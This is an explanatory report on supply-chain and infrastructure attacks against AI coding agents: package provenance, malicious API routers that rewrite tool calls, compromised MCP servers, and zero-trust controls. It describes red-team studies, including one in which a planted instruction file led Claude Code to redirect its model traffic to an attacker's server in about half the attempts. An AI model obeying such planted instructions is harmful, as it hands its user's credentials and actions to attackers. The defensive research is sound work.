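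### Trusted publishing

Attackers in several of the 2026 compromises used stolen publishing credentials. Trusted publishing, which PyPI introduced in 2023 and npm in July 2025, replaces these long-lived credentials. A maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow file may publish the package. Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding the recommendations for npm maintainers* describes this setting as a policy the registry enforces. When the workflow runs, the build service gives it a signed identity token, which the registry exchanges for a credential that expires within minutes.

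On npm, trusted publishing from GitHub or GitLab also produces a build record automatically. According to npm's documentation, this requires a public repository and a public package, and maintainers can turn it off. Releases from CircleCI, another supported build service, get no record. A missing record therefore doesn't prove tampering. The registry also still accepts ordinary tokens unless the maintainer disallows them, so someone with a stolen token can publish releases of a package even if the project has adopted trusted publishing.

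| Mechanism | What the signature covers | Who signs | Who checks | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local hash | No signature, only a stored hash | Nobody | The installer | A file that changed after the project recorded it |
| Maintainer's signature | The package file | The maintainer | A user who knows the right key | An upload by someone without the key |
| npm's signature | Name, version and hash | The registry | A developer who runs a separate command | A file altered after publication |
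| Sigstore | Any file or statement | A person or workflow with a proven identity | Anyone who knows which identity to expect | Secret signing, theft of old keys |
| in-toto plan | Steps, inputs and outputs | The owner and whoever performs each step | A verifier with the owner's key | A skipped step, a file swapped between steps |
| SLSA record | Package hash, source and builder | The build service, from level 2 | The registry or the user | A package built somewhere else |
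| TUF | The registry's lists | Several separate registry keys | The updater | Old lists, theft of a single key |
| Trusted publishing | A short-lived identity token | The build service | The registry, at upload | Theft of long-lived tokens |
| Bill of materials | The list of components | The supplier, if anybody | The customer's scanner | Components with known flaws |

### One package, three comparisons

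Suppose the agent's software downloads examplelib 2.3.1 and makes three comparisons before installing it.

**The hash.** The installer computes the file's hash, which begins with 9f2c, and finds the same value in PyPI's listing.

The installer downloads the build record and checks the signature, certificate and log entry. The record's subject has the same hash as the file, 9f2c, so the record belongs to this file.

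**The repository.** The record names example-org/examplelib, which is the repository the installer expects.

The last step depends on where the expected name came from. If the installer reads it from the project's page on PyPI, an attacker who controls the PyPI account can write a matching name there. The build record of 2.3.0, which the project already uses, is a better source, and so is a list that the company keeps itself.

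When all three comparisons succeed, the installer can reasonably believe that a workflow in example-org/examplelib ran on the recorded commit and that something in that run signed a file with this hash. That rules out an attacker using a stolen token to upload the file from their own computer, which is how LiteLLM's malicious versions reached PyPI.

The file may still contain something that the commit's source code would not produce. GitHub supplies the repository and commit, and the build can't change them. But the hash comes from inside the build, so malicious code running there can swap the file before signing. The build record and signature also don't show that the maintainers meant to make this release, that the source code is safe, or that 2.3.1 fixes the flaw. For the last of these, the agent still depends on the advisory service's reply.

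### Malware with a valid record

The xz-utils case is the best-known example of a trusted source turning out to be hostile. Most Linux systems include xz-utils, a set of compression tools. Somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for more than two years, became a maintainer, and then released two versions with a hidden backdoor that could have allowed remote access to some servers. Jia Tan signed both releases with the correct key. The engineer Andres Freund discovered the backdoor in March 2024 while investigating why SSH logins had become about half a second slower. At that point, the two versions had not spread much beyond test editions of Linux.

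A build record might have helped a little here. The release archives contained a script that was not in the public repository, so a build from the repository would not have matched them. But a maintainer could have added the script to the repository too, and the record would then have correctly traced the backdoor to the project's own code.

In 2026 attackers achieved a similar result without spending years as contributors. On 11 May they published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, within six minutes (InfoQ, *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*, 2026). One of the packages has more than 12.7 million weekly downloads. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls the attack the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid provenance.

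GitLab's advisory explains that the attackers combined a misconfigured workflow, a poisoned build cache and an identity token stolen from the build machine's memory. Patch Day Alert points out that the build records correctly named TanStack's real workflow and main branch because the attackers were operating inside the real release process. SLSA's level 3 forbids one build from planting files in another's cache, so the exploited build fell short of the strictest standard, which a valid signature alone doesn't guarantee.

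Three weeks later, an attacker compromised Red Hat's packages too. A malicious code editor extension had compromised the GitHub account of an employee or contributor, and on 29 May the attacker used that account to put malicious code into Red Hat's repositories. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) lists 32 affected packages and reports that none of them went into a released product. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* counts 96 malicious versions, published on 1 June, all with valid provenance.

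npm had tied the right to publish to a repository and a workflow filename, but not to a branch, which is a separate line of development within a repository. The attacker could therefore publish from temporary branches and leave the protected main branch alone. Proulx (2026), in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, observes that the records faithfully included the temporary branch and that nobody checked it. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* blames an optional setting that many projects leave blank.

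Attackers still use this method. In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on another compromised npm package with valid provenance.

The March 2026 attack on Axios, a JavaScript library, was easier to catch. AutoDoc Security Notes explains that the attacker used a stolen token, so the malicious versions had no build record, unlike genuine Axios releases. An installer that refused releases without a build record when earlier ones had them would have stopped the attack. A stricter rule about branches would have stopped the Red Hat packages. No rule about the repository, workflow or branch would have helped with TanStack, because all three were correct.

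### A repository name with a new owner

Trusted publishing also had a flaw in the registry's own check. The security company Bloom found that npm identified a trusted repository by its name, such as example-org/examplelib. GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token, but npm did not check it. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, somebody else could claim the old name and receive permission to publish the package. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that Bloom demonstrated this on its own packages and counted more than 1,500 other exposed packages, which together have over a million downloads a month.

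The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that the flaw affected only repositories that had never published a version of the package. GitHub also retires the names of some busy repositories, and Bloom says it excluded those from its count.

A release published this way would have had a valid build record naming the attacker's repository. That repository had the name the maintainer had registered, so comparing names would not have revealed the problem. Comparing the repositories' permanent numbers could have revealed it, if the installer knew the right number. The installer could not have learned that number from an earlier release, because the repository it belonged to had never made one.

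This is the lapsed-domain problem with a repository name in place of a domain. GitHub had already recognised the danger for tokens used to log in to cloud services. In April 2026 it announced that these tokens would include permanent ID numbers, because a new owner of a recycled name could otherwise gain access to the old owner's resources (GitHub, 2026).

Bloom reported the npm flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced its fix on 2 October. A new trusted-publishing configuration now expires unless the project uses it to publish within 48 hours, and the first successful release binds the configuration to the repository's permanent identity. The attacker would therefore have to claim the name within those two days. Nobody knows whether anyone exploited the flaw before the fix.

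### Should a person approve each release?

These attacks have revived the debate over automated publishing. npm advises maintainers to prefer trusted publishing to tokens whenever it is available. The OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm* instead calls publishing from a maintainer's own computer, with strong two-factor authentication, the most secure option today. It recommends this for security-critical libraries with a few trusted maintainers, because a build pipeline has more hidden parts and can do more damage when it fails.

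A package published by hand gets no automatic build record, so users lose the check that would have exposed the malicious Axios versions. Its security also depends on the maintainer's computer, and attackers know who the maintainers are. Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter by a Node.js developer, describes a campaign that tried to get the maintainers of several widely used packages to install fake review software.

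npm now offers a compromise in staged publishing. The automated workflow builds and uploads the package, but users can't install it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. Since September, approval has also had to wait for a malware scan (GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026)). This looks like the best of the three options for most projects. It would probably have stopped the TanStack attack, since 84 unexpected releases in a queue are hard to miss. A single malicious line in a release that the maintainer was expecting would be much harder to spot.

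### Adoption and default checks

Provenance is common among large projects but far from universal. Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* found no build records for about half of the 27 most-downloaded npm packages. Such a tiny sample of popular packages is weak evidence about the millions of smaller ones. On PyPI, about 17% of uploads in 2025 came with a signed attestation, according to the registry's review of that year.

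Few users check the records that exist. PyPI verifies attestations when it receives them, but pip doesn't check them during an ordinary installation. npm's installer compares hashes, but developers have to run a separate command, `npm audit signatures`, to verify signatures and build records. In late 2025, pnpm, an alternative JavaScript installer, added an optional setting that rejects a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of earlier releases.

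A coding agent usually runs these same installers, so it gets the same defaults unless its developer adds a check. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, reports Bloom's estimate that agents add about 70 packages a month to a typical company machine and close to 350 to a developer's, not counting dependencies. Bloom sells protection against this problem, and its customers may not be typical, but even a fifth as many packages would be more than most people are likely to review.

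Registries have made more progress with defaults that need no expertise. Trent explains that since version 12, released in July 2026, npm does not run a package's installation scripts unless the project has approved them. This removes a convenient place for malware, but it does not stop malicious code that runs when a program first uses the package, which is also when a compromised library could start changing tool results.

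### MCP servers, tool definitions and skills

Everything above applies to an MCP server that comes as a package and runs on the developer's machine. The developer can pin its hash and demand a build record. The MCP project's official registry also checks names. Publishers must prove that they control the relevant GitHub account or domain, and a listed package must contain the server's registered name. The registry does not review the code and leaves malware scanning to others.

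Pinning a tool's version matters because an update can make a long-harmless tool harmful. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, an npm package that lets agents send email, had gone through fifteen clean versions before version 1.0.16 began copying every message to an outside address. People who had pinned an earlier version were not affected by the change.

A client that uses a remote server receives no package, so it has nothing to pin or to check against a hash or build record. The server's operator can replace the program at any time, or make it behave differently for one customer, without publishing a new release. The operator could publish a build record, but the client would also need evidence that the server was running the program described in it.

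Signed tool definitions solve a smaller part of the problem. In ETDI, a proposal from 2025, a tool's provider signs its name, description, schema and version. The client checks the signature and asks the user for approval again when the definition changes. This would catch an impostor that copies a well-known tool's name, or a changed description that contains hidden instructions to the model. The signature covers only what the provider says about the tool. If the advisory service were defined as returning the first fixed release but began returning 2.2.0 instead, its definition and signature would stay the same.

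Skills are mostly text and short scripts, with no build step between the author's files and the user's, so a hash of the reviewed files establishes nearly everything a build record could. Checking that hash would have kept the malicious instructions added later out of the cloned skills on skills.sh, but the hash doesn't cover anything a skill tells the agent to fetch.

### What scanners detect

Since provenance can't show that a tool is harmless, registries and companies also scan the code. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested six scanners, including the general malware service VirusTotal and three products designed for agent tools. The test set contained 1,300 purely malicious tools, 5,727 real tools with a malicious function added and 4,846 harmless ones. The scanners missed many of the malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones, so Hu and colleagues conclude that existing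 methods can't reliably distinguish the two.

False alarms are a serious problem because malicious tools are rare. ESET blocked roughly 0.3% of the skills it examined. Suppose a scanner much better than these catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. At ESET's rate, 300 of 100,000 skills would be malicious, and the scanner would catch 270 of them. It would also flag 4,985 harmless ones, so only about one alert in twenty would be real. A company that blocked every flagged skill would lose thousands of useful ones, and a person who had to review every alert would soon stop looking carefully.

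Scanners that read source code can't examine a remote server's program because they have no access to it. An analyst can still call the server and watch how it responds, but the operator may make it respond differently to a test.

Hu and colleagues tested for 13 kinds of malicious behaviour, such as stealing credentials, encrypting files and planting false records in an agent's memory. None of the 13 is simply returning a wrong answer. The code of an advisory tool that replaced 2.3.1 with 2.2.0 could look much like that of any other lookup tool.

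## API endpoints, model routers and tool servers

A developer can check a package's hash or build record before running it, but many of the services behind an agent run on other people's computers. The developer has only an endpoint for these services, which is the web address where a service accepts requests from programs. The endpoint may belong to an API router that handles model traffic or to a remote MCP server that provides a tool. TLS confirms that the agent reached the endpoint in its settings, but it doesn't confirm that the operator is honest.

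Researchers have tested hundreds of routers and caught a few replacing the commands that models sent to agents. There is less evidence on tool servers. Criminals have used them to steal credentials and money, but the documented cases don't include forged data.

### Why encryption does not keep a router out

A model router can read and change everything that passes through it. The developer puts the router's address in the agent's settings, which makes the router the intended endpoint of the agent's TLS connection. The router decrypts the traffic and forwards it over a second encrypted connection. Its operator therefore doesn't need the false certificate that someone would normally need to read TLS traffic on a network, as in the DigiNotar attack.

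Xie and colleagues point out that routers accept requests in the provider's own format, so an unmodified agent can switch to one by changing a single address. Developers use routers for convenience and price, and some have the more pressing reason that they live in regions where model providers restrict direct access.

Routers can also form chains. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a commentary on the research by Liu and colleagues, gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The reseller gets its access from a larger aggregator, which uses OpenRouter to reach the company that runs the model. Each of these services can read and change the traffic. The developer's settings contain only the reseller's address, so the developer may not know that the others exist. If one router alters a message, honest routers later in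 the chain can't detect the change.

Stricter TLS settings do not ensure that a router delivers the model's actual reply. A developer can require one particular certificate from the router, but that only proves that the agent reached the chosen router.

### Tests of 428 routers

The main evidence on malicious routers comes from *Your Agent Is Mine*, published in April 2026. Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers from Taobao, from the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free routers from public communities. They tested each one in four steps:

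1. They registered an account with the router.
2. They ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, an isolated environment, on tasks that involved shell commands, package installations and changes to files.
3. They executed every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes.
4. A separate AI agent reviewed the suspicious runs and classified each as harmless rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

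As bait, the researchers also sent the routers credentials for Amazon's cloud service and the private key of an Ethereum wallet holding less than $50. Any later use would show that somebody had copied them from the traffic.

| What the router did | Paid (28) | Free (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

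Nine of the 428 routers, or 2.1%, tampered with tool calls. A router counted only if it replaced a command or package with one that an attacker controlled. Some of the nine hid this behaviour from short tests. Other routers may have hidden it well enough to pass, so nine is a minimum for this sample.

It is hard to tell whether paying for a router makes an agent safer. One of the 28 paid routers was bad, compared with eight of the 400 free ones, and one case is too few for a useful comparison. The absence of credential theft among the paid routers is also weak evidence. If they misused credentials as often as the free ones did, a sample of 28 would still include no cases about 30% of the time.

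The sample comes from the cheap end of the market. Most of the routers were sold or shared in Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones ran on one of two open-source templates. Liu and colleagues did not test invitation-only routers or those that companies run for their own staff. The 2.1% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to large services such as OpenRouter or Amazon Bedrock, which have much more to lose if they are caught.

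Within the cheap market, though, chaining routers raises the risk above 2.1%. If each router in a chain of three were an independent draw from this sample, the chance that at least one tampers with tool calls would be about 6%.

### Leaked keys and weak relays

A router can also expose its users by accident, because it depends on keys and relays that other people may control. Liu and colleagues investigated this with two decoy studies.

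In one, they deliberately leaked an OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where router operators gather. People used the key with GPT-5.4 to process 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. The traffic included more than seven sessions of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. It was impossible to tell from OpenAI's usage logs whether router operators had used the key directly or it had passed through several people.

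In the other study, the researchers set up poorly secured relays on 20 domains and 20 IP addresses. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that these relays received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Strangers then added them to working chains that carried real agents' traffic. The relays processed about 2 billion tokens, and 99 credentials passed through them in 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines.

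The researchers could have changed the commands in all 440 sessions. In 401 (91%), the agent ran with automatic approval, so the software would have executed a changed command without asking anyone. Automatic approval may be less common among developers in general, since people whose traffic ends up in an insecure relay are perhaps less careful than most. These users had probably never heard of the decoys, because their settings would have shown only the first router in the chain.

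Running your own router removes the unknown operator, but attackers could still break in. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* counts eleven security advisories for LiteLLM that the Python community's advisory database added on 1 October 2026. One flaw, which LiteLLM's maintainers had fixed in August, let any logged-in user make the router send its provider keys to a server the user chose.

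Attackers are looking for such weaknesses. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz set up decoys and recorded attacks on LiteLLM routers and MCP servers. The attackers stole credentials, ran commands and mined cryptocurrency. An intruder who controls a router can do everything its owner can. Whoever wrote the malicious LiteLLM package had the same power in March.

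### Three defences on the developer's machine

Once a router has altered a tool call, only the agent's software can still stop the call. Liu and colleagues tested OpenClaw, OpenCode, Codex and Claude Code and found that none checked whether a response had been altered. At least 99.6% of the altered calls reached the agent in a form it could accept.

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a developer can add without help from the model provider. They used artificial examples, so the defences may perform differently against real routers. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes the results in detail.

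The strongest of the three was a **policy gate**, which lets shell commands download files only from approved domains and install only approved packages. In the test, it blocked all 1,000 malicious commands. It also blocked 10 of 1,000 harmless ones, all downloads from mirror sites missing from the approved list. But a simulated attacker who knew about the gate got past it every time. The researchers recommend it as a coarse filter for obvious attacks.

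The gate needs more than a list of approved domains, because a router can swap one package for another from the same trusted registry. It should also block calls when it fails. Claude Code lets developers install a gate as a hook, a program that runs before each tool call, but if the hook crashes or times out, the call still goes ahead.

**Anomaly screening** scores each tool call on suspicious features. It caught 89.0% of the plainest changes but only about half of the subtler ones, and it wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless calls. For an agent that makes 200 calls a day, that means about 13 false alarms, compared with two at the gate's error rate. With false alarms limited to 1%, screening caught 43.5% of the plainest changes and almost none of the swapped packages.

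**Logging** helps developers investigate an attack afterward but does not prevent one. The agent's software stores every request and response with the router's address and a hash of the response. Each entry takes up about 1.3 kilobytes. If a router later turns out to be malicious, the developer can see which sessions and credentials passed through it. The developer cannot detect the tampering from the log alone, because it contains only what the agent received, not the model's original output.

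None of these defences can prove that a tool call came from the model unchanged, which would take a signature from the provider.

### What altered responses do to coding tasks

Liu and colleagues measured whether altered calls reached the agent, but a permission prompt or sandbox could still have stopped those calls from running. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (July 2026) tracked such calls through to execution. The study recorded coding agents working on three real bug-fixing tasks, then replayed the model's responses exactly, with one malicious tool call inserted into each run. Everything else stayed the same, so the study could attribute any difference to the inserted call.

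The experiment used 400 specially written malicious calls, 100 each for running malicious code, adding bugs, stealing private data and compromising the project's dependencies. Each call was inserted into all three tasks, giving 1,200 runs per set-up. In the crudest version, the simulated router replaced the model's whole response. In subtler versions, it also rewrote the explanation to make the malicious action look like a sensible next step.

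Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the malicious calls, even in modes that should be safer. Claude Code's plan mode is meant to stop the agent from changing anything, but it relies on instructions to the model, and the router adds the malicious call after the model has finished. Some agents can have another model review each action, but the review requests travel through the same router, which can tamper with them too.

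The researchers left out modes in which a person approves every command, so the result does not show how often people would spot a malicious call. People might notice a strange command that has no explanation, but they would probably be less likely to catch one that comes with a plausible reason, especially late in a long session.

The study then tested two extra defences on Claude Code. A list of approved domains and packages blocked between 30.8% and 44.1% of the malicious calls, depending on how subtle the change was. A separate model that reviewed each call blocked between 39.1% and 64.4%, depending on the subtlety of the change and the model used. These reviewers connected directly to their provider, so the router could not interfere with them.

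The first of these results is lower than the perfect score of Liu and colleagues' gate, a similar defence, mostly because the test material differed. Liu and colleagues tested the gate on downloads and installations, which it is built to check. In the July study, 123 of the 400 malicious calls created or edited a file instead of running a command. A list of approved domains and packages will not catch a bug that the router adds to the project's own code. The lower figures are probably closer to what a developer should expect when a router can make any change.

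Both defences also disrupted normal work by blocking harmless calls, which made up 30% to 44% of the calls blocked by the list and 9% to 53% of those blocked by the reviewing models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the fewest such mistakes, and Qwen3.6-Plus blocked at least half of the malicious calls at every level of subtlety.

Most tasks still turned out much as they would have without the attack. When the router used the crudest kind of change, the share of tasks that Claude Code completed fell by 0.9 percentage points with each of two DeepSeek models and by 7.3 points with both Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus. Runs took 0.3 to 2.1 more turns on average. A developer who only checks whether the bug is gone would usually see nothing wrong. These averages come from only three tasks, but the pattern makes sense, since an attacker has no reason to break the work that hides the attack.

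An altered call can also cause false tool results later. Suppose a router adds a call that edits the examplelib project's list of safe versions. When the agent next reads the file, it gets the altered list from its own disk, even if the router changes nothing further or has been replaced with a trustworthy one.

### Twenty relays on the open market

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) examined a more ordinary part of the market, testing 20 relays that sell access to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Ten charged less than the official price, and the rest charged the same or more. All had English websites, accepted cards or PayPal and required a deposit of no more than $15.

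The researchers screened 3,332 responses to requests for code and set-up instructions and found no confirmed malicious additions. This is reassuring but doesn't conflict with the April study. If 2.1% of such relays tampered with tool calls, a random sample of 20 would miss all of them about 65% of the time. The requests were also single questions without credentials, and no agent executed the replies, so the screening could have missed a router that tampers only with more promising traffic.

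The researchers found that four relays returned tool calls even though the request had switched tools off. None did so in a second round of tests 11 to 18 days later, and the cause is unknown. The researchers never executed the calls, but an agent's software might have done so if it relied on the relay to enforce the setting. The software should refuse any tool call that it did not permit, regardless of the request's settings.

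Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. Customers pay by the token, and Wu and colleagues confirmed that one relay charged for the extra tokens. There may be an ordinary explanation, such as a different way of counting, but a relay may also be adding its own text to the request. Added text would matter more to an agent's user than the extra charge, because it can change what the model does. The researchers could not determine which explanation was right.

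They also asked each relay up to 27 questions, five times each, and compared the answers with those from the official models. Seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the other ten showed a notable difference for at least one model. One cheap relay's version of Claude Opus 5 answered 70% of the main questions correctly, compared with 99% for the official version, and the gap was nearly as large in the second round. The difference between cheap and expensive relays could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When the researchers retested 35 combinations of relay and model, seven gained or lost a warning.

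A relay may perform worse because it has substituted a cheaper model, but altered instructions or stored answers could have the same effect. Substitution is also hard to rule out. In a simulation where the cheaper GPT-6 Luna replaced GPT-6 Astra for a quarter of the answers, the test raised a warning only 4.0% of the time.

A substituted model could make an agent easier to deceive, since models differ widely in how often they accept false results. A developer might choose a model that resists false results well but receive answers from one that doesn't.

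### Endpoint settings changed by a file

An attacker may be able to change the endpoint in an agent's settings, so even a developer who never chose a router can end up using one. Coding agents read instruction files in the folder where they work, and some can edit their own configuration.

In October 2026 Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a file that the company had found in a customer's Downloads folder. It contained instructions for Codex to install a malicious package, which Forever's software blocked. Nobody knew how the file had got there. A website can save a file to that folder without the user's approval, and the operating system's warnings about downloaded programs don't apply to plain text.

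The company's researchers then wrote their own file with instructions for Claude Code to change the address to which it sends model requests (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*). Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses suspicious ones, but it made the change in about half the attempts. Its requests then went to a server the researchers controlled, along with the user's login token.

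The researchers were interested in the token, but a server in that position is also a router. Its operator could alter tool calls, as the nine routers in the April study did, and could also alter tool results. The certificate check would succeed, because the attacker can get a valid certificate for the server's own name. So far this is a laboratory result. The file on the customer's computer was for installing malware. Forever sells protection against this kind of attack.

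Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since agents are supposed to follow instruction files. That seems too pessimistic about the endpoint, because an agent rarely has a good reason to choose where its own model traffic goes. The developer or the company could keep this setting where the agent can't write to it, and the agent's software could report any change.

### Malicious and compromised tool servers

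Unlike a router, a tool server can falsify a tool result without intercepting it, because it produces the result. If the advisory tool in the examplelib case runs on someone else's MCP server, the server's operator can make it return "2.2.0", and the connection will still pass every check.

A malicious tool server, unlike a router, can falsify only its own replies. An agent with several tools may therefore get a correct answer from another server, if that server doesn't rely on the same source.

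Like attacks on package registries, the known attacks through tool servers have aimed to steal credentials and money. In the most recent example, attackers published two fake MCP servers on GitHub that supposedly let Claude, Cursor and other agents check a user's points on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports that the servers installed malware on Windows before the agent made its first tool call. Asking the user to approve tool calls therefore could not have prevented the infection.

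The malware included a program that steals data and another that hijacks the clipboard. Clipboard hijackers typically wait for the user to copy a wallet address, then replace it with the attacker's. Apiiro, the security company that found the servers, traced 23 wallets that had received about $49,900 since February, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026). This is a small example of making money by changing one value as it passes between programs. The victims were people, but an agent that pays bills would handle the same kind of value.

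A genuine server can be dangerous too. The German web host Mittwald offered an MCP server so that AI assistants could manage customers' hosting accounts. According to *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026), a flaw in this server exposed session tokens, which keep a user logged in, and an attacker broke into 56 customer projects. These customers had connected to the right server, run by a company they already relied on. The attacker could probably have altered their websites and databases, and an agent that later read them would have received the altered version.

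Flaws in MCP software have also given malicious servers more power than they should have. *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (The Hacker News, September 2026) described a flaw that let a server divert the login process and steal credentials meant for another service. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 of the SDK fix it, but until a developer updates, connecting to a malicious server can endanger an account on another service.

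None of these reports describes a server that returned forged data to mislead an agent, though forgery would be harder to discover than theft.

### Deciding which servers to trust

The MCP specification leaves each client to decide which servers to trust, so the people who build and run agents have to make that choice. Its largest revision so far came out on 28 July 2026. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the revision moves responsibility for enforcing security from the protocol to endpoints and developers. Kale has built agent systems on MCP for two years and worries that companies will see the revision as only a performance improvement. The four main development kits supported the new version by the end of the first day, so some developers may have taken on this responsibility before reading about it.

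The security company OX examined 15,465 MCP servers listed in public directories and found that the directories did not vet them, according to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). Some servers were on expired domains, which a new owner could use to answer agents that still have the old address. Others ran through consumer tunnels, services that make a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. An agent's user would have little idea who was operating these servers.

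Coding tools add another way for a server to become trusted. A project's files can name MCP servers that the tool should start, so a developer who opens somebody else's project may start that person's servers. The security company Adversa AI compared how four tools ask for permission. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* reports that all four default to "trust". Gemini CLI lists the servers by name, Cursor CLI mentions MCP only in general terms and Copilot CLI doesn't mention it at all. When Claude Code runs on an automated build machine through Anthropic's official GitHub Action, it shows no permission prompt.

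A "trusted" server may therefore be one that a developer accepted by pressing a key, without knowing that the question was about servers. A company can do better by keeping its own list of approved servers and their exact addresses where neither the agent nor a project's files can change it. It should also remove a server from the list when the operator gives up the domain. Such a list would have kept out the fake cryptocurrency servers and those on expired domains, but it would not have protected Mittwald's customers, who would have had good reason to include their own web host.

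## Zero trust applied to agents

A list of approved servers determines which ones an agent may contact, but each server stays trusted until somebody removes it from the list. Zero trust is a security design in which an organisation decides separately whether to allow each request, rather than trusting it because of where it comes from. Much of the official advice on securing agents builds on zero trust.

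Zero trust mainly limits the harm a false result can do. It also prevents some false results, mostly those from servers the agent should never have contacted, but it does little to prevent false results from approved servers.

### The seven tenets

Older company networks relied on a firewall at the edge. Anyone inside could reach many machines, so an intruder who got past the firewall could move between them fairly freely. The Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security specialists, publicised the case against this approach in 2004, and John Kindervag of the research firm Forrester later coined the term "zero trust".

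Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, wrote the standard account for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which catalogues it as SP 800-207. They advise organisations to assume that an attacker is already on the network, and set out seven tenets:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource.
2. The organisation secures all communication, including traffic inside its own network. This means protecting the data from changes and verifying its source.
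3. It grants access to one resource at a time, for one session, with the fewest privileges the task needs.
4. Its access policy takes account of changing facts, such as the state of the requester's device and the requester's recent behaviour.
5. It monitors the integrity and security of all "owned and associated assets".
6. It checks identity and permission before allowing access, and may check again during a session.
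7. It collects as much information as possible about its assets, network and traffic, and uses this to improve its security.

Rose and colleagues call these tenets an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach. They use "subject" for any person or program that requests access, so the model applies to agents without changes.

Each connection goes through a **policy enforcement point**, which opens, monitors and closes it. A **policy decision point** determines whether the connection may open. Its policy engine makes the decision, and its policy administrator carries it out by issuing any credential for the session and configuring the enforcement point.

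Rose and colleagues compare this to an airport, where passengers pass one security check and then walk around an area where everyone is treated as trusted. Zero trust moves the check closer to each resource to make that area as small as possible.

### An advisory lookup under zero trust

The enforcement point is normally placed in front of an organisation's own resource. A company can't install one at somebody else's advisory service, but it can route its agents' outgoing connections through a gateway that does the same job.

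Suppose a company does this for the agent in the examplelib case, and someone has tampered with the advisory service so that it names 2.2.0 as the fixed release.

1. The agent's software starts the task and receives a certificate that identifies this particular agent and expires after an hour.
2. The model requests the advisory lookup. The software sends the request to the gateway, which forwards the details to the policy engine.
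3. The policy engine checks the agent's identity, the developer it is working for, the state of its machine and the destination. The advisory service is on the approved list and the agent only wants to read, so the engine allows the request and logs the decision.
4. The policy administrator configures the gateway to open the connection, and the advisory tool checks the service's certificate as usual.
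5. The service returns "2.2.0", and the gateway passes the reply on.

Every check worked correctly, but the agent still received a false result. The policy engine had no information about which release fixes the flaw.

The agent's request is checked again only if it acts on the false value. Installing examplelib 2.2.0 requires a new request to a different resource, so the policy engine has to decide again. A rule requiring a person's approval before an agent replaces a package with an older version would stop the installation. But somebody has to think of that rule in advance, and it wouldn't help if the false reply were that version 2.3.0 has no known flaw. The agent would then install nothing, so the policy engine would have no second request to examine.

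### Seven controls and their effects

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) contains the most detailed official list of controls for agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with five other national agencies, from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The ratings below are inferences from how each control works, not measurements.

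| Control | Prevents false results | Limits the harm | Helps an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each agent | No | A little | Yes |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | Rarely | Yes | A little |
| Mutual TLS | Some, from impostors | A little | A little |
| Approval of each action | No | Yes | Yes |
| Restricted outbound connections | Some, from unapproved servers | Yes | Yes |
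| Isolated execution | Some, from other tools on the machine | Yes | A little |
| Logs | No | No | Yes |

### Identity and credentials

An agent that works through a developer's account is hard to tell apart from the developer. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity, with its own keys or certificates. They also recommend keeping a register of agents and denying access to any agent or key that isn't in it. A company can build this with SPIFFE, a framework for giving programs cryptographic identities, and its implementation SPIRE, which can check what a program is before issuing it an identity.

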